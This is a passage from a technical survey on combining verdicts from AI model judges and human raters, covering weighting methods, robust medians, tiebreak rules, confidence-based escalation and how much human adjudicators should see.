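CARE can sometimes correct an error that most judges make. In one test, models checked six types of answer that contained only a punctuation mark or an empty phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the type. CARE-Tensor accepted none of the answers for two of the types, but still accepted 37% to 50% for the other four.

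CARE's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE can treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges most influenced by length. When this assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify which hidden influence is quality.

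### Protecting an average from a failed judge

A panel that averages scores also has to cope with judges that fail outright. A model may give an unreadable reply that the software records as zero, or return a number off the scale. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) show in *ROPOLL* that one such judge can shift a mean without limit. If two judges score an answer 3 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a third returns 400, the mean is 135.5.

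Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives one score, this is the ordinary median, here 3.5. When each judge scores several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, RoPoLL treats each judge's scores as a single point, so it can give less weight to a judge whose individual scores look plausible but form an odd combination.

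The geometric median limits the damage as long as most judges are sound. Suppose a share α of the judges may return anything, and the rest are all within a distance r of the true score. The geometric median is then at most

r(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

from the true score. With one bad judge in three, this limit is about 1.15r. It grows without bound as α approaches one half.

The median does not protect against an error that most judges share. If the true score is 2, and a person gives 2 while two models both give 4, the mean is 3.3 and the median is 4. The median is further from the truth because the only correct score has no effect on it. In a two-way vote, a simple majority already resists errors made by a minority of judges, but it also fails when most judges share an error.

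Acharya and colleagues tested three-judge panels drawn from 13 open models. After they replaced 30% of one panel's scores with random extremes, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. The largest gain was 540-fold, but it occurred when injected scores could lie far outside the scale, and an evaluator could reject such scores. Without injected errors, the geometric median increased the error by up to 6.4%. Unreadable replies averaged only 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably small unless a panel includes an unreliable model.

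### Ranking systems and judges together

An evaluator who only needs a ranking can estimate the judges' reliability as part of the ranking itself. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a discrimination factor γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that judge k prefers system i to system j become

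(s(i) / s(j))^γ(k),

where s is a system's strength. If A is twice as strong as B, a judge with a γ of 1 prefers A with odds of 2 to 1, and a judge with a γ of 3 does so with odds of 8 to 1. A judge with a γ of 0 chooses at random. The fitting procedure finds the strengths and discrimination factors that together make the observed votes most probable, so erratic judges have less influence on the ranking.

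In a test on Chatbot Arena data, ten model judges compared answers from 20 chatbots. Weighting the judges unequally produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. The new weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although its lead over Claude-v1 was far too small to be meaningful.

The method helped more when most judges were weak. With six weaker judges and two stronger ones, it raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. But both correlations were measured against the method's own ranking from the full data, which gave it an advantage over equal weighting.

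As Xu and colleagues note, γ measures how well a judge's votes fit the estimated ranking, not how often the judge is right. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers. Four model judges prefer A on 80% of items, while a careful person splits evenly. The fitted ranking puts A well ahead and gives the person a γ close to zero, so the only unbiased judge has almost no influence. Because the statistical model assumes that judges err independently, it can't correct for the four judges' shared bias toward longer answers. Xu and colleagues leave shared errors to future work.

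### Why the studies disagree

The reported gains from CARE and the Ising model seem to conflict with *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where simpler weighting methods did little to make up for shared errors. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit, because no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about 2.2 effective votes. But Kohli didn't test CARE or an Ising model.

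That argument is too strong, because the effective number of votes applies to an average that weights every judge equally. Eight identical judges and one independent judge are worth only 1.25 votes by the formula. Counting the eight as one judge gives two independent votes, so better weights can recover information that an equal vote loses. Those weights are hard to find, and Kohli's attempt to set them from estimated correlations had mixed results.

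The studies also use different baselines. Balasubramanian and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mainly compare their methods with other ways of pooling votes, while Kohli also compares panels with their best member. A method could beat a simple majority by several points and still do worse than the best judge, which beat Kohli's panel by 6.5 points on one dataset. None of the three studies tests all these methods on the same votes. The gains over equal voting are probably real, but they may not carry over to another panel.

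### What human labels add

A unanimous vote for output A looks the same whether the models are all correct or all misled by A's style. Any rule that uses only those votes must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

To get the missing evidence, the evaluator can have people label a random set of items, called anchors, without seeing the models' votes. These labels show how often the models are wrong together and whether their errors tend toward a particular answer. In Kohli's MNLI data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and the panel wrongly answered "contradiction" on 26 of them. With labels, an evaluator could detect this bias and require stronger evidence before accepting that answer. From the votes alone, the evaluator might conclude only that contradictions are common.

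Anchors would also correct Dawid-Skene's error on the five-judge panel. The evaluator would see that the two models are right about 75% of the time, not 100%, and that they always err together. The evaluator could then count them as one judge and regain the 81.6% accuracy. With 100 anchors, the estimate of the models' accuracy has a margin of error of about eight points, which is usually good enough because any estimate between 70% and about 93% leads to the same verdicts if the people's accuracy is known.

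The evaluator should estimate the error rates from the anchors alone. If the evaluator instead runs the Dawid-Skene procedure on 100 anchors and 900 unlabeled items together, the models still appear about 97.5% accurate, because the method counts them as right on nearly all the unlabeled items.

Anchors can't show which of the other unanimous verdicts are wrong unless the errors follow a pattern the evaluator can recognize. They also inherit any bias the human labelers share with the models. If both prefer longer answers, the anchors will make the models look more accurate than they are.

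## Who should break a tie between judges?

The best tiebreaker is a judge who makes different mistakes from the earlier judges and hasn't seen their votes. If the earlier judges were models, the best tiebreaker is usually a person. Calling a third judge only after a disagreement costs less than asking all three every time and produces the same verdicts. But a tiebreaker can't correct a mistake that the first two judges agree on.

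### The arithmetic of a tiebreak

Suppose a person and a model separately judge each comparison, with no ties allowed. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the model is right, and assume that all three err independently. The final verdict is right if the first two judges are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with that judge. The accuracy is therefore

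hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m]h.

If each person is right 70% of the time (h = 0.70) and the model is right 75% of the time (m = 0.75), one person and the model agree on the right verdict for 52.5% of items and disagree on 40%. A second person who breaks the ties gets 70% of them right, which adds 28 points and brings the panel's accuracy to 80.5%. A majority of three people would be right 78.4% of the time.

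The rule requires one human judgment for every item and a second for the 40% in dispute, an average of 1.40 per item. Three people voting in sequence make an average of 2.42 judgments per item, because two always vote and the third votes only when they disagree, which happens on 42% of items.

With the same three judges, calling the third only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts as polling all three every time, because the third vote can't change the majority once two judges agree. The order affects only the cost, so a cheap model should vote early. The table compares five arrangements, again assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

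| First two judges | Tiebreaker | Accuracy | Human judgments per item | First two agree and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model | Person | 80.5% | 1.40 | 7.5% |
| Two people | Model | 80.5% | 2.00 | 9.0% |
| Two people | Person | 78.4% | 2.42 | 9.0% |
| Two models | Person | 82.5% | 0.38 | 6.3% |
| Two models | Model | 84.4% | 0 | 6.3% |

The last two rows look best only because the table treats the models as independent, which they rarely are.

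When a person and a model vote first, they agree on the wrong verdict for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of items. These items never go to a tiebreaker, so even a perfect one could not raise accuracy above 92.5%.

The formula may also overstate the tiebreaker's accuracy, because disputed items are probably harder than average. If the second person is right on only 60% of them, overall accuracy falls to 76.5%. The model is right in 56% of its disputes with the first person, so a tiebreaker who is right less often than that produces worse results than using the model's judgments alone.

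### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule in which a second person settles disagreements between a person and a machine. If errors are independent, the rule is more accurate than a majority vote of three people whenever the machine is more accurate than a person. It can also beat the machine alone, but only if the machine isn't too accurate. Both people must disagree with the machine to overrule it. If each person is right 70% of the time, overruling the machine improves accuracy only when the machine is right less than about 84.5% of the time.

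To study shared errors, Berger and colleagues treated the first person as a leader whom the other judges copy on some items. They measured the resulting dependence with Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each judge is right. For people who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time, their formulas give these results:

| Kappa, person and model | Kappa, two people | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of three people | Person and model agree and are wrong |
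|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.5% | 78.4% | 7.5% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 76.3% | 73.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 15.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 74.4% | 73.0% | 15.5% |

When the person and the model have a kappa of 0.4, the share of items on which they make the same mistake doubles, and the share that needs a tiebreak falls from 40% to 24%. A panel with few disputes is cheaper to run, but the savings may come from shared errors. In the last row, the tree is less accurate than the model alone.

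The researchers then tested the tree on six existing datasets with known answers:

| Task | Cases | Machine | Gain over three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | Image classifier | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | Image classifier | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | Deepfake classifier | 7.9 points |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | Regression on age and prior crimes | 2.3 points |
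| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
| ForecastBench | 422 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than three people voting in sequence, and it was more accurate than majority votes of up to 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. In these cases, the main reason to prefer the tree is that a person has to approve every decision, which some laws and professional rules require.

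None of the datasets compares AI outputs, and only ForecastBench uses a language model. The tree might do better against the model alone on chatbot comparisons, where a model judge often agrees with a person about as well as a second person does. If that means the model and the people are about equally accurate, the tree has its best chance of beating both the model and a human majority. Beating both depends on people and models making different mistakes. Human errors correlated more with each other than with the machine's in five of the six datasets, but this may not hold for chatbot answers if people and models are drawn to the same style.

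A model that breaks ties between two people can also be set to favor one kind of error over another. Many models return a probability, which the evaluator turns into a vote by setting a threshold. If the threshold is so low that the model always votes yes, a yes from either person is enough. If it is so high that the model always votes no, both people must say yes. A company reluctant to replace its current chatbot could count the model's vote for a new one only when the model is at least 90% confident.

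### When two people disagree

Using a model to break ties between two human judges is no more accurate than the tree and needs more human work. It mainly makes sense when an evaluator already has two human labels per item and can't afford a third.

Nakamura and colleagues show how often a model would break a tie between two people the way a third person would. For each text in their political science tasks, they set aside one of three human coders and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with the most reliable human labels, models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The labels were yes or no, so a coin toss would have matched the third coder half the time.

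The choice of model also matters more on disputed texts. In the more reliable studies, two randomly chosen models would disagree on 7.5% of the texts that all three people agreed on and 25% of the texts they disagreed on. Replacing one model tiebreaker with another could therefore change many of the disputed verdicts.

Model judges show a similar decline when they assess AI replies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, the judge's score on a two-way label was 93% when all five people agreed, 80% when only a majority did, and about 76% when no label had a majority. The human label is less certain on contested items, so the lower scores don't prove that the model was wrong. But they give little support for letting a model settle disputes between people without further checks.

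### When two models disagree

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), later published as *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025), describes the best-documented model tiebreaker. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, judged whether an answer to a factual question was correct. If they disagreed, GPT-3.5 voted without seeing their verdicts. All three judges saw a reference answer.

The researchers collected 7,500 answers from five models to questions from five datasets. GPT-3.5 broke ties on 1,318 of them, or 17.6%. The share was lowest (4.7%) for one model's answers to questions that require combining facts from several documents, and highest (44.3%) for another model's answers to questions about recent events. Using GPT-3.5 only for ties reduced calls to it by 82% compared with asking all three judges every time, but total calls fell by only 27% because the other two still judged every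 answer. The financial saving depends on how much more the tiebreaker costs than the other judges.

On the 16 combinations of model and dataset for which the paper reports kappa, the method agreed with the majority of three human annotators more closely than any of the five individual judges did. The nine-judge panel described earlier, by contrast, usually did worse than its best member. The reference answers may explain part of the difference, because they turn judging into a matching task. When the researchers removed them, the judges did much worse. Llama's macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, fell from 0.977 to 0.566 on one set of answers. Comparisons between chatbots seldom come with a reference answer, so the method's results may not carry over.

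Badshah and Sajjad also compared their tiebreak method with a simple majority of the same three judges. The scores were within 0.1 points in 11 of 16 cases, but the tiebreak method scored 0.8 to 6.8 points lower in the other five. The two methods must give the same verdicts when the votes are the same. Badshah and Sajjad attribute the gaps to items on which the first two judges and the tiebreaker were all wrong, but those errors would affect both methods equally. Something else must have caused the gaps, perhaps judges' votes that changed between runs.

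Newer models still disagree often enough for a third vote to matter. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether AI answers about office documents made specific claims. Depending on the pair, two judges reached the same verdict as the full panel on 78% to 89% of the claims. Most disagreements involved Gemini, which was stricter than the other two. Using Gemini only to break ties between GPT and Claude would therefore save the most calls without changing any majority verdict.

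### Why a related tiebreaker adds little

If a tiebreaker between two models always votes like one of them, that model decides every item, and the other could be removed without changing any verdict. Likewise, if a near-copy of a model breaks ties between that model and a person, the person's vote almost never affects the verdict.

Partial similarity also weakens a tiebreak. Suppose three models are each right 75% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.391, the average measured for the nine-judge panel on one dataset. In the shared-source model described earlier, the first two disagree on about 23% of items. The third is right on only 63% of these, because disagreements are more common when the shared source is wrong. The three-model panel is right on 78.0% of all items.

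A person who is right 70% of the time and errs independently would be a better tiebreaker, even though each model is more accurate overall. Having this person settle the disputes raises accuracy to 79.6%, close to the tree's 80.5%, and takes 0.23 human judgments per item instead of 1.40.

The low cost comes with a risk, because the two models agree on the wrong verdict for 13.6% of items and no person sees any of them. If all those errors favored the same chatbot, they would inflate its win rate by 13.6 points. In *Cherry-pick Override*, only 13 of the panel's 27 wrong verdicts had a dissenter. If two of the three judges, chosen at random, had voted first, the dissenter would have been one of them about two-thirds of the time, so a human tiebreaker would have seen only about 9 of the 27 errors.

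A tiebreaker from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the first two judges, as the nine-judge study suggested. On all three datasets in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), three Claude judges agreed with each other more than three small judges from different companies did. But judges can agree because they are all right, and the two groups' models also differed in size. It is safer to test possible tiebreakers on labeled items where the first two judges disagree, since overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on those items.

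Clearer instructions can reduce disputes but may not make verdicts more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting the rules that judges interpreted differently made the judges agree more with each other on one set of summaries, but did not make them agree more with people. Rewriting the same number of other rules did not increase agreement between the judges. The paper recommends using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what an unclear rule should mean.

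A model can also resolve disputes by reading the earlier answers and writing a final one. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) used three models to mark the opinions in product and restaurant reviews. Each opinion had several parts, such as the feature under discussion, the words expressing the opinion and whether it was positive. Three models can easily give three different answers to such a task, leaving no majority. The study therefore gave one model the original text and all three answers, and that model produced the final set of opinions.

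The model that settled the disputes was also the best performer of the original three. Negi and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias it toward its own answers, although they gave it separate instructions for the final step. If a judge comparing two chatbot replies also settled its own disputes with other judges and never changed its mind, its first choice would always win. The study also found that the models marked individual phrases reliably but had trouble linking them the way people did. All the disputes were between models, so the study doesn't show whether a model can settle disagreements among people.

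### Why the tiebreaker should not see the earlier votes

A tiebreaker who knows the earlier votes may follow them instead of judging the outputs. Suppose a second person breaks ties between a person and a model, but in half of them accepts the model's verdict without judging the outputs. In the example where each person is 70% accurate and the model is 75% accurate, the panel's accuracy falls from 80.5% to 77.8%. If the second person always accepts the model's verdict, accuracy falls to 75%, the same as using the model alone.

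This risk is realistic because GPT-4's reasons often swayed people in the MT-Bench study. Berger and colleagues also cite research on sequential decisions in which early opinions influenced later ones too much and could lock a group into a wrong choice. Hiding which judge gave which verdict keeps the tiebreaker from deferring to a particular judge, but not from being swayed by a persuasive explanation.

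The earlier judges' explanations can still help the tiebreaker, since one judge may have noticed a false date or a broken calculation that the tiebreaker would otherwise miss. The evaluator can record the tiebreaker's verdict first, then show the explanations and record any change. This preserves the independent vote and shows how often the explanations change the result.

### When a tie is a possible verdict

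If judges are allowed to call two outputs equally good, a third vote doesn't always produce a majority. One judge may choose A, another may call a tie, and the tiebreaker may choose B.

Disagreements over whether to call a tie can be very common. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of AI answers. Among the five people whose votes the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. When two people both chose a side, they agreed fairly well (average kappa 0.68). Most disagreements were therefore about whether the difference was large enough to matter, not about which answer was better.

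If the evaluator only needs a win rate and counts a tie as half a win, disagreements between judges don't need to be settled. For example, one vote for A and one tie average to a score of 0.75 for A. If every item needs a final verdict, the evaluator should choose a fallback in advance, such as recording a tie whenever all three judges differ. Limiting the tiebreaker to the two disputed verdicts would guarantee a majority, but it would also reveal those verdicts to the tiebreaker.

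## Which comparisons should go to a human adjudicator?

Human adjudicators should review the comparisons that the model judges probably got wrong and a person would probably get right, plus a random sample of the rest. An evaluator can send an adjudicator any comparison, including one on which every judge agreed, whereas a tiebreaker sees only disputed comparisons.

Evaluators choose items for human review at random or because the models disagree, the vote is close, or a judge's confidence is low. Disagreement is the simplest signal, but it can flag too many items. In the nine-judge study, reviewing every disputed MNLI item would cover about 90% of the panel's errors but take about two-thirds of the work of judging everything by hand.

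### What a vote margin reveals

A vote margin can rank the disputed items. Suppose each judge is right with probability p, their errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. Votes on opposite sides then cancel out, and only the margin d matters. Sasahara and colleagues give the probability that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d).

With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. After an 8–6 vote, the formula gives only an 84.5% chance that the majority is right, the same as after a 2–0 vote between two advisers. After a 10–4 vote, the chance is 99.4%.

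Shared errors make large margins look more reliable than they are. The table applies the earlier shared-source model to nine judges who are each right 70% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.391.

| Vote | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors | Share of items, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 70.0% | 35% | 6% |
| 6–3 | 92.7% | 38% | 12% |
| 7–2 | 98.6% | 61% | 23% |
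| 8–1 | 99.7% | 81% | 33% |
| 9–0 | 99.95% | 92% | 26% |

When the shared source is right, nearly all the judges are right too, so a close vote suggests that the source is wrong. In this model, narrow majorities are wrong more often than right. Reviewing the 5–4 and 6–3 votes would cover 18% of the items and 40% of the errors, compared with 18% of the errors for a random sample of the same size.

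A narrow margin is a good reason to review an item, but a wide margin is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because judges can share the same errors. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers with strongly correlated errors were unanimously wrong on about one item in 66, compared with one in 20 million if their errors were independent. An evaluator with labeled items can directly count how often majorities of each size are right.

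### Can a judge's confidence reveal its errors?

Confidence can also rank items when there is only one judge. A common measure of its usefulness is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is useless for finding errors, and 1 means it separates right from wrong verdicts perfectly.

Early model judges were bad at stating their confidence as a number. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence on two sets of comparisons. The probability the model assigned to its chosen answer was more useful, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.73.

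Stated confidence has since become much more informative, at least for strong models on some tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers. The 2024 figures come from other benchmarks, so the change in tasks may explain part of the difference.

Confidence is least useful for choosing which comparisons to send to people when the judge is wrong with high confidence. Jev, the decision model described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.84 on pairs of answers written in the same style, but 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. When it checked general answers for false claims without any reference text, its AUROC was 0.50, but its average confidence was 0.91. On that task, sending only low-confidence verdicts to people would have been no better than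 choosing at random.

### Trust or Escalate, step by step

Jung and colleagues turned confidence into a rule for accepting some verdicts and withholding others. It works as follows:

1. Ask a cheap model judge to make the same comparison five times. Each time, first show it five example comparisons with one human rater's choices. Average the resulting probabilities. The output with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence. If the examples have only one human label each, vary the examples instead of the raters.
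2. Collect about 500 comparisons with human labels. Starting with a very strict confidence threshold, count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people, and calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. Loosen the threshold gradually and stop before the limit exceeds the chosen target.
3. Accept the judge's verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise, pass the comparison to a stronger judge with its own threshold.
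4. If the strongest judge is not confident enough either, give no verdict. The evaluator can send these comparisons to people.

The upper limit allows for chance variation in the labeled sample. If a judge disagrees with people on 30 of 300 accepted items, the observed rate is 10%, but the one-sided 90% upper limit is about 12.6%. The threshold would therefore meet a target of at most 15% disagreement, but not one of at most 10%.

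The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of possible labeled samples, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at the target rate or better on new comparisons of the same kind. The evaluator can choose a figure other than 90%. The guarantee covers the average over accepted verdicts, so agreement may be much lower on one topic or for one chatbot. It also doesn't ensure accuracy if the human labels are wrong.

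Nor does it ensure an accurate win rate, because the remaining disagreements could all favor the same chatbot.

The guarantee can fail if the labeled comparisons are not a random sample of the kind the judges will see later. New chatbots, harder prompts or a different group of human raters could cause this. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds on one group of chatbots and applying them to another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but this test did not cover changes in prompts or raters.

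The original results used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, which are now far behind the best judges. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade of all three models accepted 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

The cascade's cost depended on how many simulated raters it used to estimate confidence. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison, but with one it cost about a third less than GPT-4. Using one rater instead of five lowered the share of comparisons accepted only from 63% to 61%.

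People also disagreed more about the comparisons that the cascade declined to judge. On average, 82% of raters chose the majority answer on these, compared with 90% on the ones it judged. A single adjudicator's decision is therefore less conclusive on the declined comparisons.

### Accept-or-escalate methods in 2026

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler confidence estimate. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities the judge gives for preferring the same output. If the judge favors whichever output comes first, the average moves toward 50% and the method is more likely to withhold a verdict.

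Under their threshold rule with a 10% error target, each correct verdict on the labeled set adds 0.1 to a total, each error subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. A threshold that accepts 100 verdicts can therefore pass with nine errors but not with ten. In tests on human preferences, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. But the guarantee holds on average over possible labeled sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. Jung and colleagues' rule limits how often that happens.

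*JEV-as-a-Judge* tested escalation with much stronger judges. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 Astra took over when Jev's average confidence was below 0.9. On 1,610 held-out comparisons, the cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. It escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of Jev's errors. In a separate analysis that included factual questions, escalating by confidence was 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.0% for escalating at random for the same cost.

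Different tasks need different thresholds. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, where Jev alone was right 76% of the time, the researchers set stricter thresholds using 100 labeled pairs per task. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

How the evaluator uses the labels to choose a threshold also matters. In repeated simulations, when the evaluator chose the cheapest threshold whose measured accuracy loss was within two points, the loss on other items exceeded two points 40% to 50% of the time. Allowing for sampling error, as Jung and colleagues do, reduced that rate to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

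A weak first judge has to escalate more comparisons to approach a stronger judge's accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small model Kev-4B had to pass 80% of comparisons on one benchmark to Claude Opus to come within a point of Opus's accuracy. With Perplexity's Decider as the first judge, escalating 17% was enough to match Opus. Escalating Kev-4B's least confident verdicts still beat escalating at random by 1.5 to 5 points.

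Escalating to another model can't correct an error that both models make. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the thresholds in hindsight. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, perhaps because a reasoning model can work out the answers to those questions. The other 15 errors would have remained at any threshold. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) addresses this by calling another judge only if its vote is likely to add enough information beyond the existing votes to justify the cost.

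In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the system tries a second evaluation mode on uncertain items before withholding a verdict, which lets it accept more verdicts under the same error limit. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies the accept-or-withhold approach to conversations and suggests human review as an option for withheld pairs. None of these results shows that people would judge the withheld items better.

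### People must do better on the cases they receive

The best evidence on that question comes from factuality ratings of single sentences, not from comparisons. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each with a high-quality human reference label. A model with a search engine rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed with the majority. Paid raters gave each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

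| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with people deciding the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. On the other 1,638 sentences, the model was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so sending those to people would have made the results worse. The 62% cutoff was chosen using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

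The change in accuracy from human review is

share of items reviewed × (human accuracy − model accuracy on those items).

Here that is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. Low model confidence is therefore not enough to justify review. If a model judge is right 60% of the time on a set of difficult proofs and the available raters are right 50% of the time, review lowers accuracy. An evaluator can check whether review would help by having these raters judge a small labeled sample of the cases they would receive.

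The same comparison determines how much a review is worth. If a person is right 75% of the time on a certain kind of item, the model is right 60% of the time, and a wrong verdict costs $20, a review is worth up to 0.15 × $20, or $3. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, also weighs the cost of errors against the cost of review, but assumes that human reviewers catch every error sent to them. In this example, that assumption would raise the apparent value of a review to $8.

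### What the adjudicator should see

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also tested whether the model's work could help people rate the low-confidence sentences. Each group of raters saw different parts of it, such as search results, quotations, reasoning and the final rating.

Showing people the model's reasoning and rating together caused anchoring, where they gave too much weight to the model's answer. When the model was right, individual raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and rating were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing the model's confidence as well did not prevent this.

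Showing only search results and quotations worked better. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and left it about the same when the model was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing arguments for both possible ratings avoided anchoring but didn't improve accuracy.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters who could see this evidence decided the low-confidence sentences by majority vote. Practice may explain part of that gain, because some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided raters had improved considerably and the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the model's full output, including its rating and confidence, made them less accurate.

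For chatbot comparisons, this suggests giving adjudicators the material they need to check the answers, such as source documents or test results, and withholding the judges' verdicts and arguments until the adjudicators have decided. This is an inference from a different task, and some chatbot comparisons depend on preference, so there is no evidence to look up.

### When the reference label is wrong

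Blind review matters most when adjudicators decide whether a model or an earlier human label is right. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, adjudicators who saw the models' reasons usually sided with two models against the original label, but the rate depended strongly on the models' claim.

The adjudicators agreed in 43 of 44 cases when both models flagged an unsupported claim in a summary, but in only 27 of 40 when both marked the summary as having nothing wrong. A specific accusation may be easier to verify than the absence of any error. It may also lead a reader to find fault with an acceptable phrase. Blind review of the same summaries would help separate these explanations.

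*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides stronger evidence that some reference labels are wrong. A member of the research team reviewed disputed items without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. These items included 26 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark of factual errors, where both Jev and GPT-6 had contradicted the label. The reviewer found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of the 26 cases.

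Correcting the labels changed which judge scored higher. On the 240 HaluEval answers in this part of the study, Jev scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7% with the original labels. With the corrected labels, GPT-6 scored 98.3% and Jev scored 95.8%.

Other benchmarks had more reliable labels. On JudgeBench, Jev and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 comparisons, and the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with Jev on one. This confirmed the large gap between the two that the original labels had shown. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a model is right whenever it contradicts a label.

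### Discussion among adjudicators

When several adjudicators review the same item, they can vote separately or discuss it first. The evidence favors separate votes, although it comes from a task that is only loosely related. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two claims about science or technology, read a debate between two AI systems, and chose again.

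In small groups of people, individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, then fell to 62.2% after a discussion of three to ten minutes. In the mixed groups described earlier, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, which could be due to chance.

When the researchers instead combined people's separate answers by majority vote, group accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of these gains came from reading the debate rather than from voting. Confidence still helped predict accuracy, since individual answers were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An evaluator could therefore ask for a second adjudicator when the first is unsure.

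Forcing a group to agree can make it less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (26% versus 18% of the time). But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers instructed some judges in these panels to hold mistaken beliefs, so the figures may not apply to ordinary model judges.

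As with a tiebreaker, the evaluator should record each adjudicator's decision before any discussion.

### Why unanimous verdicts need random audits

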